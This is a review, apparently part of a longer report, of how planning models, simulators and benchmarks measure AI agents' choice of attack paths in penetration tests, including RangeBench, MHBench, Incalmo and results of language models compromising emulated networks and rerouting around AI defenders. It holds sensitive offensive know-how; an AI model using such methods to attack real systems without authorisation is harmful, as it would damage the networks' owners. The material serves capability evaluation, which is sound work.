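*Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?* (2013), a related paper by the same three researchers, gives a simple example. A machine could be in any of eight configurations, each with probability 1/8. A scan that identifies the operating system family rules out four of them, and the probability of each remaining configuration rises to 1/4.

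In the fictional network, the searches for the credential from *w* and *s* have so far been independent, with chances of success of 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose instead that the credential is on exactly one of the two machines, *w* with probability 0.2 or *s* with probability 0.8, and that a search always finds it if it is there. The first search has the same chance of success as before, but if the attacker searches *s* and finds nothing, the credential must be on *w*.

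At that point, an attacker who holds *s* and hasn't yet attacked *f* has to break into *w* (0.6), find the credential there, and take *f* from one machine or the other (0.75). With separate gambles, the chance of success is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.09. With a hidden location, it is 0.6 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.45. An attacker who failed to update would underestimate the chance of success by a factor of five and see little reason to go on.

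A search can also miss a credential that is there. If a search of *s* misses it one time in ten, the chance that it is on *s* after a failed search is (0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.29. A second, more careful search of *s* might then be worthwhile.

### From a plan to a policy

To isolate the effect of not knowing where *c* is, suppose that every break-in, search and attack on *f* works. The fixed plan of four actions through *s* succeeds only if the credential is on *s*, a chance of 0.8. A policy can succeed every time:

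1. Break into *s* and search it.
2. If *c* is there, attack *f* and log in, for a total of four actions.
3. If not, break into *w*, search it, attack *f* and log in, for a total of six.

On average this takes 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4 actions. A policy that starts with *w* also always works, but takes 5.6.

Now suppose a scan from outside could reveal which machine holds the credential. The attacker would then always need four actions plus the scan, so scanning first would save effort only if the scan took less than 0.4 times the effort of an ordinary action. If the two locations were equally likely, the attacker would need five actions on average without a scan, so the threshold would rise to the effort of one action. The value of exploring therefore depends on how uncertain the attacker is. An agent may waste effort by scanning everything before acting or by never scanning.

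Sarraute and colleagues designed their model to make this kind of decision. Core Impact's usual method was to scan extensively, then plan as if the most likely configuration were the true one. The scanning took time, created a lot of network traffic, and still left some uncertainty. A POMDP policy can limit scanning to cases where the result might affect the next action.

It can also work out when to stop. In the paper's example, the attacker has two exploits for two programs on one machine, and the same protective setting blocks both. Success is worth 100 and each attempt subtracts 10. Before any attempt, the second exploit has about a 20 per cent chance of success, so its expected value is 100 × 0.2 − 10 = 10. If the first exploit fails, the protective setting is probably on. The second exploit's chance then falls to about 5 per cent and its expected value to −5, so the policy is to give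 up on that machine.

### Why exact solutions become infeasible

In that example, one machine with two programs and one protective setting has 19 possible states, not counting the state the model needs for ending the attack. Ten such machines together have 19¹⁰, or about 6 trillion. The policy also has to cover infinitely many possible beliefs about these states.

Sarraute and colleagues therefore split the problem into four levels:

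1. Divide the network at the points that every route to a particular area must pass through.
2. In each part, compare the paths to each valuable group of machines and pick the best.
3. In each group, choose which machine to attack first.
4. Solve a POMDP for the attack on each single machine.

The method then passes the value of attacking each machine back up through the levels. With around 100 machines and 100 exploits, it took less than 37 seconds. It could be compared with a POMDP of the whole network only for up to six machines. In those comparisons, the method's attacks were about 2 per cent worse on average and 14.1 per cent worse at most.

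The paper notes that the best strategy may be to switch between machines depending on what has worked so far, but the third level commits to one machine in advance. Because of this simplification, the method can adapt its choice of exploit on a single machine much better than its choice of route, which matters for tests of path-finding. The small measured loss is only weak evidence that the simplification does little harm, because a network of six machines offers few opportunities to switch.

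The attacker in this model also knows how the machines connect and what the firewalls allow, and is uncertain only about the machines' software. The model treats a stolen password as a connection between machines, so the attacker is assumed to know about it. Representing an attacker who doesn't know whether *c* is on *w* or *s* would require changing the model.

### Planning without probabilities

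A POMDP also needs an initial probability for every configuration, and nobody has a reliable way to obtain these. *Simulated Penetration Testing as Contingent Planning* (Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues, 2018) replaces the probabilities with a list of possible configurations. Its planner produces a tree of actions that branches on what the attacker observes.

In the fictional network, such a tree could start with either *s* or *w*, because both trees reach the database wherever the credential is. Without the figures of 0.2 and 0.8, the planner can't determine that starting with *s* takes fewer actions on average.

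In Shmaryahu and colleagues' model, the planner assumes that every uncertain connection is open and finds the shortest path to the target. The attacker tries to take over the first machine on that path, and the planner recalculates the path from each new foothold. The attacker may give up only when every route to the target is known to be blocked.

The team tested the contingent planner on models built from scans of two real organizations' networks. It took 116 seconds for a network of 35 machines and 3,270 seconds for one of 95. They also compared it with a POMDP solver on tiny networks. With three machines and six vulnerabilities, the solver took 3,349 seconds and the planner took 0.19 seconds. The planner's plan earned about 18 per cent less reward. With one more program and one more vulnerability, the solver failed to finish.

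These networks were real, but part of the uncertainty was artificial. The scans had revealed each machine's operating system, and the team hid it by treating any operating system found in the same part of the network as possible for that machine. Like the earlier models, theirs gives the attacker the network's layout from the start.

### How the models relate

Hoffmann's survey classifies planning models by what the attacker is uncertain about and how complicated the actions are. The attacker may be uncertain about nothing, the outcomes of actions, or the state of the network. Actions may be simple hops between machines, may combine several privileges without losing any, or may have any effects, including the loss of privileges. The fictional network belongs in the middle group for action complexity.

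The first dimension determines what the attacker can do after a failure. Contingent planning, which came after the survey, fits between the MDP and the POMDP in difficulty:

| Model | What is uncertain | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Classical planning | Nothing | The plan has no instructions |
| MDP | Outcomes of actions | The attacker takes the next action in the policy, but learns nothing about other actions |
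| Contingent planning | Network state, as a list of possibilities | The attacker rules out possibilities |
| POMDP | Network state, with probabilities | The attacker updates the probability of each possibility |

Hoffmann compares the attacker to the driver in the Canadian Traveller Problem, a puzzle in which some roads on a map turn out to be blocked. The driver has to go back to find another route, but the attacker in these models keeps every machine already taken and can continue from any of them.

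Under monotonicity, an attacker loses nothing by going back to try another option. For an AI agent, going back can be difficult even when every foothold still works, because the agent has to remember what it holds and which options it hasn't tried. In their review of earlier systems, Tung and colleagues describe two recurring problems with language-model agents: they lose track of their context and repeat actions, and they have difficulty backtracking after an exploit fails. A planner has neither problem, because its software keeps an exact record of the state. A planning model can therefore show the best next step, but not how hard it will be for an agent to take it.

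### What agents do with less information

*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI agents' success depends on what they know at the start. Its system builds cyber ranges much as a planner builds a plan. AI agents first attacked 239 vulnerable systems one at a time and recorded the access each attack needed and the access it gave. The system then joined attacks into chains of three, so that each attack provided the access the next required, and produced 1,840 candidate ranges. An agent with instructions for every attack completed 1,148 of them (62 per cent).

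Many of the rejected chains had matching preconditions and effects on paper but didn't work in sequence, for example because an exploit relied on a connection that the network blocked. Plans that nobody has tried on real machines may fail in the same way. Some of the rejected chains may still be possible, since a different agent completed 12 of the 150 that were sampled.

The 1,148 working ranges form a test called RangeBench. It contains 287 different attack chains, each in four networks with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible machines. Every chain has three vulnerable machines in successive layers of the network. Jiang and colleagues tested four models with three levels of information:

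- L0 gives the address of the entry point and the goal.
- L1 adds the network's topology, meaning how its parts connect.
- L2 adds the services on the target machines, the known flaw in each, and any credentials the agent needs.

Each agent had one attempt per range at each level, with a limit of 300 turns and one hour. These are the shares of attempts that completed the whole chain:

| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 |
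|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

The topology added only 2 to 5 percentage points, while the details of the targets added 17 to 36. The small gain from topology may not hold in general, because each range has only one intended route and a map can't help an agent choose between routes. L2 provides several things at once, and the study can't separate their effects. Because the flaws are public, an agent told which one to use may already have learned during training how to exploit it.

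A larger collection of Kimi-K3's attempts suggests that having less information reduces its success more after it takes over the first machine than before. At L2, it took over the first machine in 74 per cent of attempts, and 76 per cent of those went on to complete the chain. At L0, it took over the first machine in 46 per cent of attempts, and only 33 per cent of those completed the chain. One likely reason is that even at L0 the agent has the address of the entry point, but it has to find the later targets and credentials itself.

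### Depth and network size

All the results for depth come from L2. Kimi-K3 reached the first, second and third targets in 73.8, 64.2 and 55.7 per cent of attempts. Across the four models, between 24.5 and 47.0 per cent of attempts that compromised the first machine failed to complete the chain. Jiang and colleagues call this a "sustained-compromise gap".

The gap doesn't show that agents get worse as they go deeper. Kimi-K3 reached the first target in 73.8 per cent of attempts, and about 87 per cent of the attempts that reached one target went on to reach the next. If each step had been as hard as the first, only 40 per cent of attempts (0.738³) would have finished. The later rate may be higher because the agents that got through the first step tended to be on easier ranges. To test this, evaluators would have to start every agent from the same foothold, which the study did not do.

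Larger networks reduced success rates moderately and increased effort more sharply. Kimi-K3's success rate fell from 60.8 per cent in the smallest network to 50.2 per cent in the largest, and the other models' rates also fell by about 10 percentage points. Kimi-K3's median number of tool calls rose from 104 to 177, and its median time rose from 33 to 57 minutes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median time in the largest networks was just over an hour, including delays outside the agent's control, so some attempts probably ran out of time.

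These comparisons also used L2, so the agents already knew which machines to attack, and the rest were only distractions. An agent without a list of targets might find a larger network much harder, but the published comparison doesn't cover that.

Chance could account for some of the differences because there was only one attempt per condition. Jiang and colleagues calculate a cautious margin of 16 percentage points for comparisons on the same chains. The gain from L1 to L2 exceeds this margin for every model, but the gain from the topology, the effect of network size and the gaps between neighbouring models do not. The team also counted refusals as failures, so a low score may partly reflect a model's refusal to attack. They did not test the stronger Astra models that solved Zero Energy.

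### What a full map leaves out

At L2, an agent is in nearly the same position as a classical planner. It knows where to go and which flaws to use, so if it fails, it probably had trouble carrying out the attack or ran out of time. A success shows that the agent can follow a route through several machines, but not that it could have found the route itself.

Comparing the levels comes closer to a test of exploration, because the agent at L0 has to discover its targets. But RangeBench's chains are linear, so an agent that gets stuck can look harder for the next step or try another way of exploiting it, but has no second planned route. The comparison therefore tests how well an agent finds what is on the network, but not how it chooses between several uncertain routes.

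To include that choice, evaluators could hide a fact that determines the best route and change it between runs. In the fictional network, they could put the credential on *s* in some runs and on *w* in others. If it were always on *s*, they couldn't tell from the result whether an agent that went straight there had a good policy or only a fixed plan that happened to fit.

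## Should path-finding be tested in a simulator or on emulated machines?

A simulator stores an abstract description of a network and uses rules to compute the result of each action. An emulated network runs real operating systems and services on virtual machines or containers, so an attack succeeds only if its commands work on real software.

Researchers built most of the simulators for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards over many thousands of attempts. Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026), in *The MAL Simulator*, compare several earlier simulators with their own:

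| Simulator | Main user | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| NASim | Attacker | Machines grouped into subnets, with services and exploits |
| CyberBattleSim (Microsoft) | Attacker | Machines, their flaws and stolen credentials |
| CybORG | Defender | A network under attack, as in the public CAGE challenges |
| CyberWheel | Defender | Routers, subnets and machines |
| MAL Simulator | Both | Any attack graph written in the Meta Attack Language |

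### One step in each kind of test

Suppose an attacker in the fictional network controls the web server *w* and wants the file server *f*. In a simulator like NASim, the agent picks an exploit from a list and names *f* as the target. The program checks that the agent has discovered *f* and can reach it through machines it controls, and that *f* runs the service the exploit targets. It then draws a random number to decide whether the exploit succeeds, here with probability 0.5. If it does, the program marks *f* as compromised and returns an updated description of the network.

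On emulated machines, an agent that writes its own commands has much more to do. It has to find out that *w* can reach *f*, identify the software on *f*, choose or write a suitable exploit, send it through *w*, and check whether it worked. If the exploit fails, the flaw may be missing, the connection may have dropped, or the agent may have made a typing error. Only a missing flaw is a good reason to try another route, so an agent can abandon a good route because of its own mistake, which can't happen in the simulator.

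An emulated test can also have the agent choose from a predefined list of actions. *NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023) extends NASim with an emulator that accepts the same actions as the simulator. The agent acts on real software but doesn't write the commands itself. Fixed code translates each action it chooses into a command for Metasploit, a standard penetration-testing tool, and sends the command through machines the agent already controls.

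### What a simulator makes easy

Simulators are fast. Janisch and colleagues ran 204,800 actions in about six minutes on two processor cores. Training two defenders in the MAL Simulator, each on 2 million steps, took about two hours. On the cyber range that the simulator represents, a defender could act at most once every 30 seconds, so 2 million steps would have taken nearly two years.

The difference in speed isn't always so large. PenGym, another system based on NASim, carries out each action on real machines but uses several techniques to save time. In Nguyen (2024), *Realistic Pentesting Training Framework for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, training the more complex algorithm on the most complicated scenario took about 17,000 seconds in PenGym and 14,000 in NASim. Speed also matters less for language models, which need no training in the simulator and take time to generate text in either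 kind of test.

For testing path choice, a simulator's bigger advantage is probably control over the network. The simulator's rules define the true graph, so the closed-world assumption holds by construction. For a small network, an evaluator can calculate the best policy and compare every choice with it. The evaluator can also make the same step fail for every agent to see which ones find another path. A simulated exploit also cannot harm an outside system.

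Emulated networks are harder to control than simulators. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the mishaps in its experiments. Simulated office workers turned machines back on after the defender had shut them down. The automated attacker malfunctioned for several rounds, and the team credited the defenders with stopping it. They found the fault only when they compared the results with those of a defender that did nothing.

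Simulators can have faults too. *CybORG++* (2024) reports bugs in the second CAGE challenge that probably influenced the strategies of the defenders trained on it. One bug made the program treat a decoy for one service as a decoy for another. The evaluator knows the true graph of such a simulator, but bugs may make that graph differ from the one the designers intended.

### What a simulator leaves out

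When a simulator lists the available actions, the agent doesn't have to think of them itself. If "break into the web server" is on the list, an agent that would never have thought of going back to *w* may still pick it. The simulator also removes mistakes in carrying out actions. The models in Zero Energy discovered a step that the designers had overlooked, which an agent in a simulator can't do.

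Some simulators also make part of the route choice for the agent. In NASimEmu, the agent names only the target of an attack and the software works out where to launch it from, so attacking *f* from *w* or from *s* would be the same action. NASimEmu doesn't model stolen credentials either, so it can't represent the search for *c*.

CyberBattleSim comes closer, because the agent names both machines and, where necessary, a credential. But *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* points out that it focuses on what happens after the first break-in and leaves out the initial search for machines and flaws. According to *CyGIL* (2021), Microsoft itself warns that CyberBattleSim is too abstract to apply directly to real systems.

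The MAL Simulator could represent the fictional network almost unchanged, because each attack step can require either all of its preconditions or any one of them. It also assumes monotonicity, even when a defender is active.

Simulated dead ends can also be too simple. In NASimEmu's simulator, an exploit works wherever the matching service is running, so an agent never meets a promising service that turns out to be patched. In scenarios with a fixed layout, the simulator also sets up each machine independently, so the agent can't learn anything about the others from a failure on one.

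### Do simulated results carry over?

Janisch and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent in their simulator and ran it on an emulated network of 10 machines, including the router and the attacker's own machine. The agent took over a machine in one subnet, found no valuable data, and switched to another subnet, where it reached the data at step 17. The agent did change path, but it had probably learned in training that one of the two subnets never holds valuable data. This was a single run, so there is no success rate to compare with the simulator's.

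Some actions in that run failed because of unreliable connections or for no obvious reason. The agent had no memory, and a failed action left its view of the network unchanged, so it usually chose the same action again. This repetition let it recover from these failures, but an agent like this could also keep trying an exploit that will never succeed.

Nguyen's comparison of NASim and PenGym covers more runs. In the smallest scenario, agents did about equally well on real machines whether they had trained in NASim or PenGym. In the middle one, NASim-trained agents performed well in simulation but needed many more steps on real machines. In the largest, NASim-trained agents often failed, while PenGym-trained agents reached the goal in every trial.

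Much of this gap came from mistakes in NASim's rules, including how it handled firewalls and scans. After Nguyen corrected them, agents trained in NASim did nearly as well as those trained in PenGym, which needed an average of 1.4 to 8 fewer steps in the largest scenario. This suggests that an abstract simulator can still be useful if its rules are right, but Nguyen found the mistakes by comparing NASim with real machines.

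Moving an agent between simulators can be just as difficult. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, trained attackers in CyberWheel and tested them without further training in another simulator, NetSecGame. They tried three ways of converting what the agent sees and does from one simulator to the other:

| Conversion | Success in CyberWheel | Success in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
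| None beyond making the data fit | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Hand-written matching of observations and actions | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| The same, plus a trained adapter | 60.5% | 45.2% |

An agent acting at random succeeded in 0.2 per cent of NetSecGame runs. The adapter makes the drop in performance between CyberWheel and NetSecGame look much smaller, mainly because it lowers the CyberWheel score. The success rate in NetSecGame is about the same with or without the adapter.

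In CyberBattleSim, the agent won all 20 of its runs with the adapter, but with hand-written matching alone it won none and took over no machines. A score in a simulator can therefore depend heavily on how the agent receives information about the network. The same may be true of language models, which receive it as text.

These results provide little evidence about route choice, because the CyberBattleSim network was a chain and the hand-written matching let the agent choose only which machine to move to the next kill chain phase. Saika and colleagues leave branching networks and full emulation results to future work. So far, they have found that on emulated machines, transferred agents use a similar mix of action types to an agent tested there directly, but an agent could use the right mix of scans and exploits on the wrong machines.

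The MAL Simulator provides better evidence of route choice, but only in simulation. Its developers made 30 variants of a network, with about 800 attack steps each, and trained an attacker on 15 of them. On the other 15, it scored −301 on average, compared with −717 for breadth-first search, −736 for random choice and −797 for depth-first search. An attacker lost a point for each attempt that gained nothing of value, and a run ended only when it had reached every goal, so the scores mostly reflect wasted effort. The trained attacker did almost as well on the new variants as on those used in training (−288), so it hadn't just memorized routes. However, the search methods are easy to beat because they had no way to distinguish promising steps from useless ones. The team has not tested this attacker on the emulated network that the model is based on.

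### Defenders on a cyber range

The team did test its defenders there. The cyber range had 37 virtual machines, and an automated tool attacked it for two hours at a time, over 134 runs. The defenders could shut machines down or cut them off from other subnets, and lost points both for compromised machines and for disruption. One version of the attacker explored widely, and the other kept to machines on the fastest route to its target. These are average scores, with simulated office workers active on the range:

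| Defender | Simulator, with false and missed alerts | Range, exploring attacker | Range, direct attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with false and missed alerts | −60,355 | −8,597 | −5,812 |
| Simple rule: act on every alert | −61,653 | −12,157 | −9,525 |
| Trained with perfect alerts | −62,453 | −14,270 | −13,205 |
| Does nothing | −81,336 | −10,875 | −2,883 |

The simulator and the range use different scales, so only the rankings are comparable. The three active defenders kept the same order in every column. But doing nothing, which was clearly worst in the simulator, ranked second against the exploring attacker and first against the direct one. The simulator also used different attackers, so the move to real machines isn't the only cause of the change. Five people with experience reading security logs did the same task on the range and averaged about −2,900 against both attackers.

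This is indirect evidence about attacking agents, because a defender doesn't have to find a route. But it suggests that simulator results may rank similar agents correctly and still be wrong about whether any is useful.

Comparable results for attackers on branching emulated networks are scarce, and CybORG can't readily be used to produce them. Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, describe CybORG as supporting both simulation and emulation, but Janisch and colleagues report that its developers never published the emulator and had stopped working on it. Tung and colleagues found that most tests of language-model attackers used single machines, networks without internal divisions, or simulators. The one benchmark they found with attacks across several machines was not yet public.

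### Language models in simulators

*DefenderBench* (2025) turns CyberBattleSim into a text game. After each action, the language model receives a structured description of the network it has discovered so far. Its score is the share of machines it takes over, regardless of route. One of the two network types is a chain, which has only one route.

MITRE's OCCULT project uses a simulator called CyberLayer, which requires more of the model because it has to write commands instead of picking from a list. A program still works out the results. A member of the team told Infosecurity Magazine (*MITRE*) that CyberLayer was meant to be indistinguishable from a real terminal. In *OCCULT*, Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2025) found that the Llama and Mixtral models of the time did markedly better as attackers in CyberLayer than earlier models. They could have improved by choosing better routes,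 writing better commands or both. The models tested are also far behind current ones.

*Proving the Utility of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Simulations* (2026) compares different routes more directly. It uses three language-model attackers, each with its own instructions:

- The first scans everything within reach before attacking.
- The second follows the kill chain outwards from machines it already controls.
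- The third goes straight for services known to be valuable.

Comparing the three can show which strategy suits a network, but not whether a model would have picked that strategy itself, because the instructions specify which one to use.

Entries in the CybORG challenges are even less relevant. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) tests language models in the fourth CAGE challenge, but as defenders.

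Tests outside pure simulators can have a similar limitation. In *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026), language models act in a controlled test environment and adapt to what happens, but each of the two scenarios is an ordered chain of tasks, as in RangeBench.

These experiments have so far shown that language models can act in simulated networks and that newer models do it better. They provide little evidence about whether a model chooses well between routes or recovers when one fails.

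### Matching the test to the question

The right kind of test depends on which part of path-finding the evaluator wants to measure:

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does the agent choose well among options it has been given? | Simulator |
| Does it still choose well when real software fails for unclear reasons? | Emulated network with ready-made actions |
| Can it think of the options and carry them out? | Emulated network where it writes its own commands |
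| Can it find routes the designers missed? | The same, but scored only on whether it reaches the goal |

The second test requires software that turns an agent's choices into commands. NASimEmu provides this for reinforcement-learning agents, and Incalmo, which Anthropic developed with Carnegie Mellon University, provides it for language models.

The most informative design is to run the same graph in the first three ways. Suppose an agent in the fictional network holds *s* and *c*, and its attack on *f* from *s* has just failed. The evaluator records how often it then tries *w*. If it does so in 90 per cent of simulated runs, 80 per cent of emulated runs with ready-made actions, and 40 per cent of runs with its own commands, the agent can evidently choose the right route when it sees the options, and most of its difficulty is in thinking of the step or carrying it out. If the rate is already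 40 per cent in the simulator, the agent has trouble with the choice itself, and better hacking skills may not help much.

This comparison is fair only if the versions match. The simulated and emulated networks should be generated from one description, as in NASimEmu. The evaluator should run each step many times on the emulated machines and use the measured success rates in the simulator, because experts' predictions of difficulty can be badly wrong for AI agents. The agent also needs the same starting information and the same limit on attempts in every version. If it does better on the emulated machines than in the simulator, most likely either a rule is wrong or the agent has found a step missing from the graph, and the evaluator should be able to tell which from the agent's log.

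## How is an AI agent's choice of path scored?

To score an agent's path, evaluators build a ground-truth graph of the network and compare the agent's log with it. The log contains commands and their results, so evaluators must first decide which edge of the graph, if any, each part of the log represents. Several commands can correspond to one edge. If an agent attacks the file server *f* from the web server *w*, corrects a mistake in its exploit and sends it again, both tries count as one attempt at the edge from *w* to *f*.

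This produces an ordered list of the edges the agent tried, with a note of whether each attempt succeeded.

### Five measures of a path

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Valid-edge rate | Share of the agent's attempts that match an edge in the graph and whose preconditions the agent had met |
| Overlap with a reference path | Share of the steps on one chosen route that the agent also tried |
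| Detour ratio | Number of attempts the agent took to reach the goal, divided by the number of steps on the shortest route |
| Time in dead ends | Share of attempts, or of time, that gained nothing useful for reaching the goal |
| Recovery after failure | Of the failures that left another route open, the share after which the agent tried one |

Suppose the evaluators of the fictional network choose this reference path: break into the staff computer *s*, attack *f* from *s*, find the credential *c* from *s*, and log in. An agent instead breaks into *w*, attacks *f* from *w*, breaks into *s*, finds *c* from *s*, and logs in. It took three of the four reference steps, so its overlap is 75 per cent. Yet all five of its steps are valid, it reached the database, and its path is only 1.25 times as long as the shortest (5 ÷ 4).

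The step the agent missed was the attack on *f* from *s*, which it didn't need because it already had *f*. Its choices were also sensible, because *w* is easier to break into from outside than *s*, and the attack on *f* is equally likely to work from either machine.

Suppose two other agents start on the reference path, but their attacks on *f* from *s* fail. Both then find *c* on *s*. One breaks into *w*, takes *f* from there and logs in, while the other gives up.

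| | Uses both machines from the start | Switches after a failure | Gives up after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the database | Yes | Yes | No |
| Valid-edge rate | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Overlap with the reference path | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Detour ratio | 1.25 | 1.5 | – |
| Attempts in dead ends | 0 of 5 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| Recovery after failure | No failures | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

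The agent that gave up has the same overlap as the one that used both machines and succeeded. Evaluators can avoid this problem by accepting any valid route. They don't need to list every route, because a program can check whether the agent had what it needed for each step.

However, the valid-edge rate overrates agents when used alone. All three agents score 100 per cent, and so would an agent that tried every possible action in turn.

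The detour ratio can mislead too, because it ignores the chance of success. An agent that relies on *w* alone can reach the database in four steps and get a perfect ratio of 1, but this plan has only a 0.06 chance of working. The five-step plan through both machines has a 0.12 chance. Bad luck also raises the ratio. After its attack failed, the agent that switched took the fewest further steps possible, but still scored 1.5. Evaluators can correct for this by recalculating the shortest route after each failure.

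Whether the agent tries another route is a better measure of recovery than whether it succeeds. An agent that holds *s* and *c* after the attack from *s* fails has only a 0.30 chance of still reaching the database, so even a perfect agent would usually fail from there. Evaluators should also exclude failures caused by the agent's typing errors, since these are no reason to change route.

Another approach is to score progress through phases. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) does this for 1,435 attempts by six AI models at hacking puzzles. One of its measures, the share of phase changes that move forward, averaged 0.80 when the agent had demonstrably exploited the target and 0.50 when it had got the answer by a shortcut.

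This measure gives little information about the choice of route. In the fictional network, which has four phases (initial access, credential access, lateral movement, collection), the reference path takes *f* before *c*, so it moves forward in two of its three phase changes. The agent that used both machines moves forward in three of four. The reference path therefore scores lower, even though the order of *f* and *c* makes no difference to the attack.

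### Reference solutions in MHBench

Singer and colleagues compared logs with reference solutions for MHBench, a set of 40 emulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. They designed ten networks by hand, based on published breaches and common layouts, and generated the other 30 with a program. The agent's goal is to steal data or take full control of important machines. For each network, the team drew an attack graph by hand and wrote a minimal sequence of commands that carries out the attack.

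They used MHBench to test Incalmo, their own system, against several existing ones. The best existing system, ExpertPromptShell, gives a language model an ordinary command line and instructions written with an expert's help. To find out why it usually failed, they divided its work into tasks and compared these with the reference solutions. This took a lot of manual effort, so they did it only for the two networks where ExpertPromptShell had done best.

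They labelled a task irrelevant if its command and the machine it ran on didn't appear in the reference solution. They then checked by hand that it wasn't part of an alternative solution. For the remaining tasks, they checked whether the agent had written the command correctly.

The agents had trouble both choosing tasks and carrying them out. Depending on the model and network, 47 to 90 per cent of the tasks were irrelevant, and 6 to 41 per cent were wrongly executed. The paper describes the second range as a share of relevant tasks in one place and as a share of all tasks in another.

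### Is exploration irrelevant?

The irrelevant tasks included guessing passwords, looking for misconfigured files and attacking services that had no usable flaw. Some of this was probably wasted effort, but an agent often can't know that a service is secure until it has checked. A reference solution contains only the steps that an attacker who already knew the network would take. In the fictional network, a search of *w* for the credential fails four times out of five, and every such search would count as irrelevant if the reference path went through *s*. Searching *w* can still be reasonable for an agent that has already broken into it.

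A later test on MHBench networks suggests caution in judging password guessing. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent failed to gain administrator rights with two known exploits, then succeeded by guessing a default password. Guessing can therefore work in these networks, though this doesn't show that the earlier agents' guesses were good ones.

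Milner and colleagues classified 52 per cent of agents' steps as reconnaissance and only 15 per cent as exploitation. Reconnaissance steps such as scans may not match any edge in an attack graph, because each edge leads to a new privilege and a scan gives the agent only information. If evaluators count scans as invalid, a careful agent will get a low valid-edge rate.

A better method would score exploration separately, by whether its result could have changed the agent's next action. Some waste is obvious without a reference path. In one MHBench run, Incalmo with the model Claude Haiku 3.5 took over all 15 external web servers twice, which added 35 minutes.

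### What made Incalmo succeed

Incalmo separates planning from execution. The language model chooses among five high-level tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, look for information, and steal data. Ordinary programs then carry out the chosen task. Supporting services record what the agent has discovered, suggest possible attack paths, and maintain control of captured machines.

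Singer and colleagues gave Incalmo and ExpertPromptShell the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, and five attempts of up to 75 minutes at each network. The table gives the number of networks, out of 40, in which each system reached a given result:

| Result | Incalmo | ExpertPromptShell |
|---|---|---|
| Captured at least one important machine or set of data | 37 | 3 |
| Did so in all five attempts | 28 | 0 |
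| Captured at least half of them, over all attempts | 21 | 0 |
| Captured all of them, over all attempts | 9 | 0 |

These measure outcomes rather than the choice of path. Most of the networks have only one successful route, so Incalmo's advantage can't come mainly from choosing better between working routes. It could come from finding the route more easily, carrying out the steps more reliably, or both.

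The team tried to separate these effects by changing one part of Incalmo at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the five high-level tasks with 19 more detailed ones | No success in any of 10 networks, with any of 10 models |
| Stop the planning model from using the record of discoveries and the attack-graph service | Success in 1 to 5 fewer of the 10 networks, depending on the model |
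| Use a language model instead of ordinary programs to carry out all five tasks | No success in any of 3 networks |

The high-level tasks seem to matter most. This and the last row suggest that execution was a major obstacle. But the five tasks also make planning easier, because the model has fewer options and needs fewer decisions to complete an attack. The 19 detailed tasks were also ready-made, so badly written commands can't be the only cause of the complete failure with them.

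The second change doesn't show how much the attack graph helps, because it removed the model's access to two services at once, while the programs that carried out the tasks kept using both. For example, the program that moves to another machine gets possible paths to the target from the attack-graph service, so software still did some of the route-finding in the reduced version. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on Incalmo, also acknowledges that the team built some of its tools with these test scenarios in mind, so Incalmo might do less well on unfamiliar networks.

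Incalmo's failures are more informative about path choice. It failed completely in three networks that required scans from both outside and inside. The planning model didn't seem to take into account that a scan from a captured machine could reveal things that a scan from outside could not. In some other runs, the model captured one target and stopped, although the attack-graph service could have shown it further paths. Better execution would not fix these planning errors.

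### Newer models on the same networks

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones depend less on Incalmo. Anthropic later tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with only standard tools. The model stole data in two of five attempts on the network based on the Equifax breach, but in five of the nine networks tested it made no meaningful progress without Incalmo. In *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), Schneier notes that the model recognized the publicly known flaw at once and wrote an exploit without looking anything up. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better knowledge of public flaws, which also reduces the need to explore.

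Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an hour on each of eight MHBench scenarios, without Incalmo. The model captured 67 of 164 flags, including every flag in the four small and medium-sized scenarios.

They also tested whether the attacker could get around a defender. In a network of six machines, an AI defender secured one of the two web servers, and the attacker got in through the other. It captured four flags instead of six, and took 38 or 53 minutes to capture the first, depending on which model was defending, compared with 29 minutes without a defender. This is some evidence of rerouting, although the second server had the same flaw as the first, so the attacker didn't need a new method. When AI defenders secured every machine, the attacker captured nothing. That result is weak evidence about its ability to recover, because there may have been no route left to find.

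The even newer Astra models have solved Zero Energy, so the 2025 failure rates are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

### Storing alternative steps

Evaluators can also include alternatives in the reference solution itself. Schlör, Bohn and colleagues do this with BraceGreen, which they describe in *Towards Knowledge Graph-Grounded Evaluation of Agentic LLMs on Cybersecurity Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2026). BraceGreen covers 112 attack steps across seven deliberately vulnerable machines from a public collection. The team started from published solutions, filled in missing steps, and ran the commands on the machines.

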